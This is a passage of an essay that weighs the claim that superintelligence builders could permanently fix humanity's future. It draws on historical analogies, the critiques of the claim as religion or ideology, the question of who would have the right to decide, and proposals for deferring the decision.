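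But an effect also ends when the same thing would have happened by then anyway. Suppose a new law has a 0.1% chance of repeal each year, and that without it the country would have had a 2% chance each year of adopting the same law later. The law lasts 1,000 years on average, but r, the yearly chance that its effect ends, is about 2.1%, so passing it makes a difference for only about 48 years on average. Lock-in makes a choice matter for longer only if the world would otherwise have ended up in a different state that was just as hard to leave.

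Tarsney thinks r is probably higher for reforms of values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo such reforms, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails. Finding a change that is both lasting and important is hard, but he accepts that people can make trivial changes that last. For example, if you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep enough, it will probably still be there in a million years, and it wouldn't be there otherwise.

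Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that decisions in which long-run effects outweigh everything else are rarer than many longtermists suppose. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper gives three reasons: our actions may not have persistent effects, we may be unable to predict the effects that do persist, and we may be unaware of the options that would do the most good in the long run. The effects of large events can fade quickly. The atomic bomb killed or drove out most of Hiroshima's people in 1945, but by about 1958 the city had as many inhabitants as before the bombing.

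One reply is that a few good options can affect many decisions. If paying for an asteroid survey does enormous long-term good, anyone with money to spare could choose that option. A defender of the fixing claim can also say that Thorstad is describing ordinary decisions, and building the first superintelligence isn't one. That is fair, but the decision may still face his three problems. The builders would need to know of an option whose effects last and turn out roughly as they expect.

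### An empire, two religions and two constitutions

As an example of people overrating their own time, MacAskill cites the Chinese statesman Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king had done so by 221 BC, named himself First Emperor and expected his dynasty to last for ten thousand generations. It fell within 15 years, after Li Si had been executed. But later dynasties kept much of Qin's system of appointed officials, and modern Chinese characters descend from the script that Li Si supposedly standardised. Li Si therefore had a better case than MacAskill allows, because the moment did matter, although the dynasty he was trying to establish did not last.

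MacAskill allows that people in the past may have had a rare chance to shape lasting values, including through religion. Christianity has lasted for about 2,000 years and has more than two billion followers, who still baptise and read letters that Paul wrote in the first century. But much else has changed. For example, the medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and the Vatican now has a bank. Paul also seems from his letters to have expected the world to end soon, so he is very unlikely to have been planning an institution that would last until the twenty-first century.

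The prophet Mani did plan for the long term. He wrote his own scriptures in the third century because he believed that the followers of Jesus, Buddha and Zoroaster had corrupted their teachings by writing them down afterwards. His religion spread from the Roman Empire to China, but it had died out almost everywhere by about 1500. Despite taking unusual care to preserve his exact words, Mani was less successful than a founder who expected history to stop.

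Surviving religions can also make persistence look easier than it is. If people found 10,000 religious movements, and each has a 0.5% chance of ending in any given year, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will last 2,000 years by luck alone. But several have lasted about that long, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. A religion with millions of followers, trained clergy and schools for children is presumably much harder to end than one with twelve followers, so r can fall as an institution grows.

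Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted less than twenty years, but the American one has been in force for 237. If it had faced a 5% chance of replacement each year, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 190,000, so the actual annual chance must have been much lower.

The framers of the US Constitution wanted it to serve their descendants, but they didn't get all they intended. They protected slavery in several clauses, but Americans abolished it in 1865 after a civil war. They expected presidential electors to use their own judgement, but political parties soon took over the choice. The hardest clause to change gives every state the same number of senators, an arrangement that James Madison, often called the father of the Constitution, had argued against. The clause's effect has also changed,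 because the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest in 1790 and has nearly 70 times as many today.

The Japanese constitution comes closer to what the fixing claim describes. In February 1946, about two dozen Americans on General Douglas MacArthur's staff drafted it in just over a week, while their army occupied the defeated country. Japan's parliament adopted it with some changes, and nobody amended it in the 75 years after it took effect in 1947. A small group with overwhelming power deliberately set the basic rules of a large country, and the wording far outlasted the occupation. Most of the democratic institutions have worked roughly as the drafters hoped, though they probably lasted because Japanese voters came to value them.

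The best-known article of Japan's constitution renounces war and says that Japan will never maintain armed forces. By 1950, with a war under way in Korea, the Americans wanted Japan to rearm. Japan founded its Self-Defence Forces in 1954 without changing a word of the article.

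## Objections to the claim as ideology and as a claim to authority

Some critics of the claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future spend little time on its premises. They object that the claim is religious expectation in technical language, that it mainly serves the people who make it, or that nobody would have the right to fix humanity's future even if they could. Critics often combine these objections, but each needs its own evidence, and the objection about rights gets stronger if the claim is true.

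### The comparison with religion

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for rising above the human condition. For most of history, people expected to do this through prayer or good behaviour. In the twentieth century some looked to technique instead, and Brin's examples include Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He then said he thought a singularity very likely, because the alternative was too awful to accept. He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom. Dread of the alternative is a poor reason to believe anything, and the history he had just described should have made him wary of it.

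Max More made the same comparison and used it better. He thought the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world, and concluded that such an attractive idea needed careful checking. His own objection, that slower people and companies would hold a superintelligence back, doesn't depend on the comparison.

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci worked out the parallel in detail. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about robots: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and new bodies to live in it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares texts such as the Book of Revelation mainly with the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The last column of the table adds the claim that the singularity's builders could fix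 humanity's future.

| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | The fixing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die | Nothing in particular |
| What comes next | God's kingdom, free of evil | A virtual world of machines and uploaded minds | Any lasting arrangement, good or bad |
| What happens to people | They receive angelic bodies | They copy their minds into machines | It depends on what the builders choose |
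| Who decides | God, by a plan already made | Nobody, because evolution leads there anyway | The builders |

Kurzweil's ideas closely parallel the ancient texts, and he hardly hides it, since he has called his work a "spiritual quest". But the comparison doesn't fit well with the claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future, because the ancient texts treat the outcome as settled in advance, while on this claim it is still open and certain people will settle it. The comparison is therefore a stronger objection to calling the singularity inevitable than to worrying about who will control it.

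Geraci also claims that the apocalyptic tradition in Western culture caused these beliefs. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. This is decent evidence that religion affects how people feel about robots, but weaker evidence about where the idea of a singularity came from. The sociologist James Hughes, whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), calls such expectations "pancultural". If he is right, they need not have a specifically Jewish or Christian source.

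Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) still uses the comparison, drawing on Geraci to describe a dream in which the world is broken, the body is bound to die, and technology will repair both.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Yudkowsky objected to this. Besides his three schools of thought about the singularity, he described a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called Apocalyptism. In his account, somebody reads a blog post about a newspaper article, misses all the arguments, and reports that some nerds expect something enormous to happen and that it's "geek religion". He complained that this reading leaves out the premises and so contains no thesis anyone could assess.

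He was right that a belief can have a strange origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves.

The origin of a belief matters when you are relying on someone's word. Suppose you give a prediction a 10% chance of being right, and then learn that a well-informed engineer believes it. If she is three times as likely to believe it when it's true as when it's false, your estimate should rise to 25%. If she would have believed it either way, because she is afraid of dying and would be saved if it came true, your estimate should stay at 10%, since her belief is then not evidence for or against the prediction.

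The claim that the builders could fix humanity's future rests partly on arguments that anyone can check, such as the arithmetic of error-correcting copies. Describing believers' hopes doesn't refute those arguments. But the claim also rests on the judgements that this generation is the decisive one and that the builders would understand what they were choosing. No calculation shows either, so it is fair to ask what the people making those judgements would like to be true.

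If people's forecasts reflected a hope that machines would save them from death, they should tend to predict that the machines will arrive just in time. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find it. But more than a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Some bias therefore probably affected the forecasts, though apparently not the religious hope of escaping death.

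In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Hughes argues that people who think in millennial terms tend to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them. Someone who knows this can check a forecast for those faults without rejecting it.

### Whom the claim serves

Other critics ask who gains when people believe the claim. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) compared writers who announce the technological future to ancient soothsayers. In its account, these writers claim special knowledge and collect lecture fees and book contracts, while their readers get the comfort of thinking the future is already decided. The column warned that such prophecies can fulfil themselves, because people who might have objected decide that objecting is useless.

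In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence are "a strategy for power". In his account, company leaders warn that the technology could destroy humanity, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and so justify enormous investment, light regulation and decisions made by a few people. He points out that Altman and Elon Musk both warned about AI while founding companies to build it, and that Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. He also thinks Microsoft's leverage decided the dispute over Altman's dismissal in 2023.

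The OpenAI episode shows that commercial interests can beat a board that is supposed to serve humanity, but not that anybody invented the warnings to help the business. O'Sullivan offers no document or witness as evidence of that. Some of his history is also imprecise. For example, he credits von Neumann with Good's idea of machines that improve their own design. He also cites an American executive order as evidence that governments now concentrate on speculative dangers, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

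He also claims that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI does today, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about readers, but a survey can't show how legislators and charities divide their limited time and money.

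The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a longer history of the goal of building AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page for their 2024 paper, attributes the goal's dominance in AI to a group of overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal to Anglo-American eugenics. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. They also trace funding from wealthy supporters of these movements to AI companies, and argue that the companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

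Huxley's career is evidence about transhumanism in the 1950s, but very weak evidence about whether a machine could enforce a constitution for a million years. Gebru and Torres have a more direct argument against the claim that builders could fix humanity's future. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what counts as success, but that nobody can run the same kind of test on a machine that is supposed to do everything. If they are right, the machine's builders will know less about what they are bringing about than the claim requires.

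Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet they share assumptions that would strike most outsiders as odd, much as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan argues that sharing assumptions in an argument doesn't make people members of one ideology, and that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also answers Torres's charge that the movements are a secular religion, replying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933 and that there is nothing sinister in doing so.

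Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI may wipe us out within 30 years worry about AI, while those who don't worry more about the climate, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because two people who agree that a project carries a 1% risk of extinction can still disagree about whether to allow it, depending on how much weight they give to people not yet born, and about who should decide.

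### Becker and his reviewer

In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker argues that visions of endless growth, immortality and escape into space suit the billionaires who pay for them. He says these visions reduce every problem to one that technology can solve and make the pursuit of profit look like a service to humanity. His evidence comes largely from physics and biology that people who promote the visions ignore. Mars, for instance, would be a worse place to live than Earth was even after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

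In *The penalty of Adams*, a furious review, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself. According to Ćirković, Becker calls superintelligent AI a fantasy but wants heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. Becker also says that people will never settle space, but that trying to will drain resources from better causes. Ćirković argues, roughly, that nobody buys insurance against things they believe don't exist, such as vampires.

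Becker does not contradict himself about space, because a doomed project can still waste a great deal of money. The same is true of AI if the rules are meant to limit what companies do, such as using up electricity or selling unreliable products, while pursuing a goal they never reach. He would contradict himself only if he wanted protection from the superintelligence. The fixing claim is similarly ambiguous, since a company could gain lasting power over a country by persuading its government that superintelligence was coming, whether or not it ever came.

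Ćirković makes a stronger point about motives. Becker writes of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", then acknowledges a few pages later that his own book was supported by a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which a head of General Motors endowed. Almost everyone who writes about the future for a living has a paymaster. Drug regulators sensibly ask to see the trials instead of taking a maker's word that its medicine works, and they don't assume that the medicine fails because the maker would profit if it worked.

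### "If" and "then"

Writing about the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how a speculation can gain authority without gaining evidence. Someone begins with an "if", such as "if machines can one day enhance our brains", and follows it with a "then" that requires a response today. By the end of the sentence, the listener treats a mere possibility as something that is coming. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce and that people were wasting it on imagined futures.

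The fixing claim is easily stated as an argument for a race: if superintelligence will let its owner rule the world, we must build it before our rivals do. Suppose there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 10% chance that its first owner could then dominate everyone else. The race would be a response to a danger with a 2% probability, but it would start at once, would certainly cost a lot, and may make the danger more likely.

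Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave new technology without ethical guidance until it was too late to matter. She argued that the value of speculation lies in how much good it does, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A 2% chance of permanent tyranny deserves far more than 2% of our attention. Her reply and Nordmann's complaint can both be right, because it makes sense to study an unlikely disaster and to be suspicious of anyone who uses it to demand power now.

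### Warnings

Many people who claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future are trying to prevent that outcome. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote about AI-enabled coups so that governments would prevent them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warned against building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Becker thinks that even sincere warnings of doom act as advertising. Religion News Service quotes his article in The Atlantic, in which he says that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation, because both make the product sound almost unlimited in power. His argument has some merit, since an investor who hears "this could end the world" may conclude that the product must work very well. But a theory that counts both praise and condemnation as advertising is hard to test without looking at what the warnings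 lead to. A warning serves a company if it brings in more money and leads to fewer rules, whatever the speaker intended, but not if it persuades a government to close the company's data centres.

The critics' argument also gives some support to the claim they attack. O'Sullivan says that the prophecy draws money and researchers away from other kinds of AI, leaving fewer alternatives to the future it predicts. In the same way, a sound bank can fail because enough people believe it will. If governments become convinced that a handful of companies will decide everything, they may give those companies the money, secrecy and legal protection that would let them do it.

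### Whether anyone would have the right

O'Sullivan notices that people move from the claim that AGI's builders could determine the future to the claim that they should. Once people accept that AGI is inevitable, he writes, they seem to have conceded that "a small group of technologists should determine our future". This doesn't follow, because even if the technologists were the only people able to determine the future, that wouldn't give them the right to do so.

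One objection to the builders' claim of a right to fix humanity's future is that the people affected have not consented. Subscribing to a chatbot does not mean agreeing to live under a constitution that its maker has written. Inventors have never asked everyone's permission, but people could still censor, license or ignore the printing press after it was invented. A decision for billions of people also cannot wait until all of them agree. Democracies act without unanimous agreement, and one reason the losers of an election accept the result is that there will be another election, a reason that a permanent decision would remove.

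Defenders of expert control may say that the public doesn't understand the technology. O'Sullivan answers that citizens debate transport policy without knowing how engines work. Whether machines should enforce a treaty for ever is a question about how people want to live, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't give anyone special authority to answer it.

A second argument, about moral error, draws on the philosopher Evan Williams, who argued in 2015 that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. Nearly every past society was, and there are many separate issues to get wrong, such as the treatment of animals, prisoners, the poor and future generations. Suppose there are ten such questions, and a group has a 90% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, its chance of being right about all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the group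 made all its answers permanent, it would probably make at least one serious mistake permanent. The same reasoning applies to a parliament, so a fair procedure wouldn't make it safe to make every answer permanent. The argument has a limit, though, since a society that is right about slavery has good reason to want that answer to last.

The problem is worse for people not yet born, because they have no say at all. Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, after which a new majority would be living under laws it had not made. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years.

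Madison replied that the dead also leave benefits, such as roads and victories in war, and can fairly leave the debts that paid for them. He also argued that laws that kept expiring would put all property in doubt. He thought people tacitly agreed to a law if they could repeal it and didn't, and that this agreement was enough. His answer is sensible for ordinary constitutions but fails for a locked-in one, because leaving a law in place doesn't show agreement when people can't repeal it.

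A permanent regime could wrong the people living under it even if they would not have existed without it. Most people alive in the year 3000 would be in that position, because the regime would change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so they could hardly say that it made them worse off. Similarly, a child born into slavery may owe her existence to the arrangements that brought her parents together, but her owner still wrongs her.

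The builders' best defence is necessity. They may say that if a ruthless rival is about to seize control of the future, someone decent has to do it first. Emergencies can justify things that would otherwise be wrong, but usually only while the emergency lasts. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, and he was supposed to step down within six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Necessity might justify holding off the rival, but it doesn't justify writing everyone's values afterwards.

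### Leaving the decision to others

People who believe that lock-in is possible have suggested ways for the builders to avoid deciding humanity's future themselves. Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had wanted machines to find their own goals, proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves what he wants better than doing what he says.

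A superintelligence would apply this to everyone:

1. It works out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be.
2. It looks for the points on which these improved wishes agree.
3. It acts on those and leaves the rest alone.

He wanted to give programmers no reason to fight over who writes the goals, since they would all write the same ones. He also wanted to stop them from hijacking humanity's future with their own opinions.

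The programmers would still have to decide whether to count only living people, how far to "improve" them before asking, and how to handle disagreement. Suppose three people, once improved, rank three futures A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever future the machine picks, a majority would prefer another. Having the machine do nothing in such cases would also be a choice. Nobody would really have consented, either, because the machine would act on a prediction of what people would say. Yudkowsky himself later described the scheme as too ambitious for anyone's first superintelligence.

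In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then enter a "long reflection", in which it works out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Ordinary life would go on, and anyone could join the debate. Hanson objected in 2021 that somebody would have to spend a very long time stopping everyone else in the world from acting early. That sounds a lot like a world government, which might not want to stop preventing change after doing so for centuries.

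The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, who presumably have different views of the distant future. You can support the ban without believing that the builders of superintelligence could fix humanity's future. The second condition is unusual because it would give the public a veto even over a safe machine. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure support, or whose support counts, and a referendum in the United States, for example, would leave out about 96% of the people affected.

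### Whether keeping options open also fixes something

Each of these proposals limits what people may do. A group that wanted to build a superintelligence or settle another star this century would be bound by a decision that others had made. People would also die during a century of reflection. About 60 million die each year, and anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing will think it could have saved many of them.

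Still, a rule that postpones a choice leaves more futures possible than a rule that makes it, as long as the postponement ends. Suppose that people choosing between two permanent arrangements would have a 60% chance of picking the better one today and a 90% chance after fifty years of discussion. If they wait, there is a risk, s, that someone seizes power and chooses for them. If the usurper is as likely to choose well as badly, the chance of a good result from waiting is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.5s, which is above 60% as long as s is below 75%. If the usurper would certainly choose badly, waiting is better only if s is below a third. People who agree about the value of reflection can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how dangerous waiting would be.

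The body that enforces the delay may itself usurp control of the future. To keep everybody else from fixing the future, it would need to inspect data centres, and perhaps laboratories and launch sites, in every country. A would-be dictator would want much the same powers. Dividing them among several governments would reduce this risk, as would an end date that the inspectors couldn't extend on their own.

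An end date can work. The American Constitution protected the slave trade, even against amendment, until 1808, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January of that year, the first day it could. But in the twenty years for which the framers had postponed the question, ships brought in tens of thousands more people to be sold.
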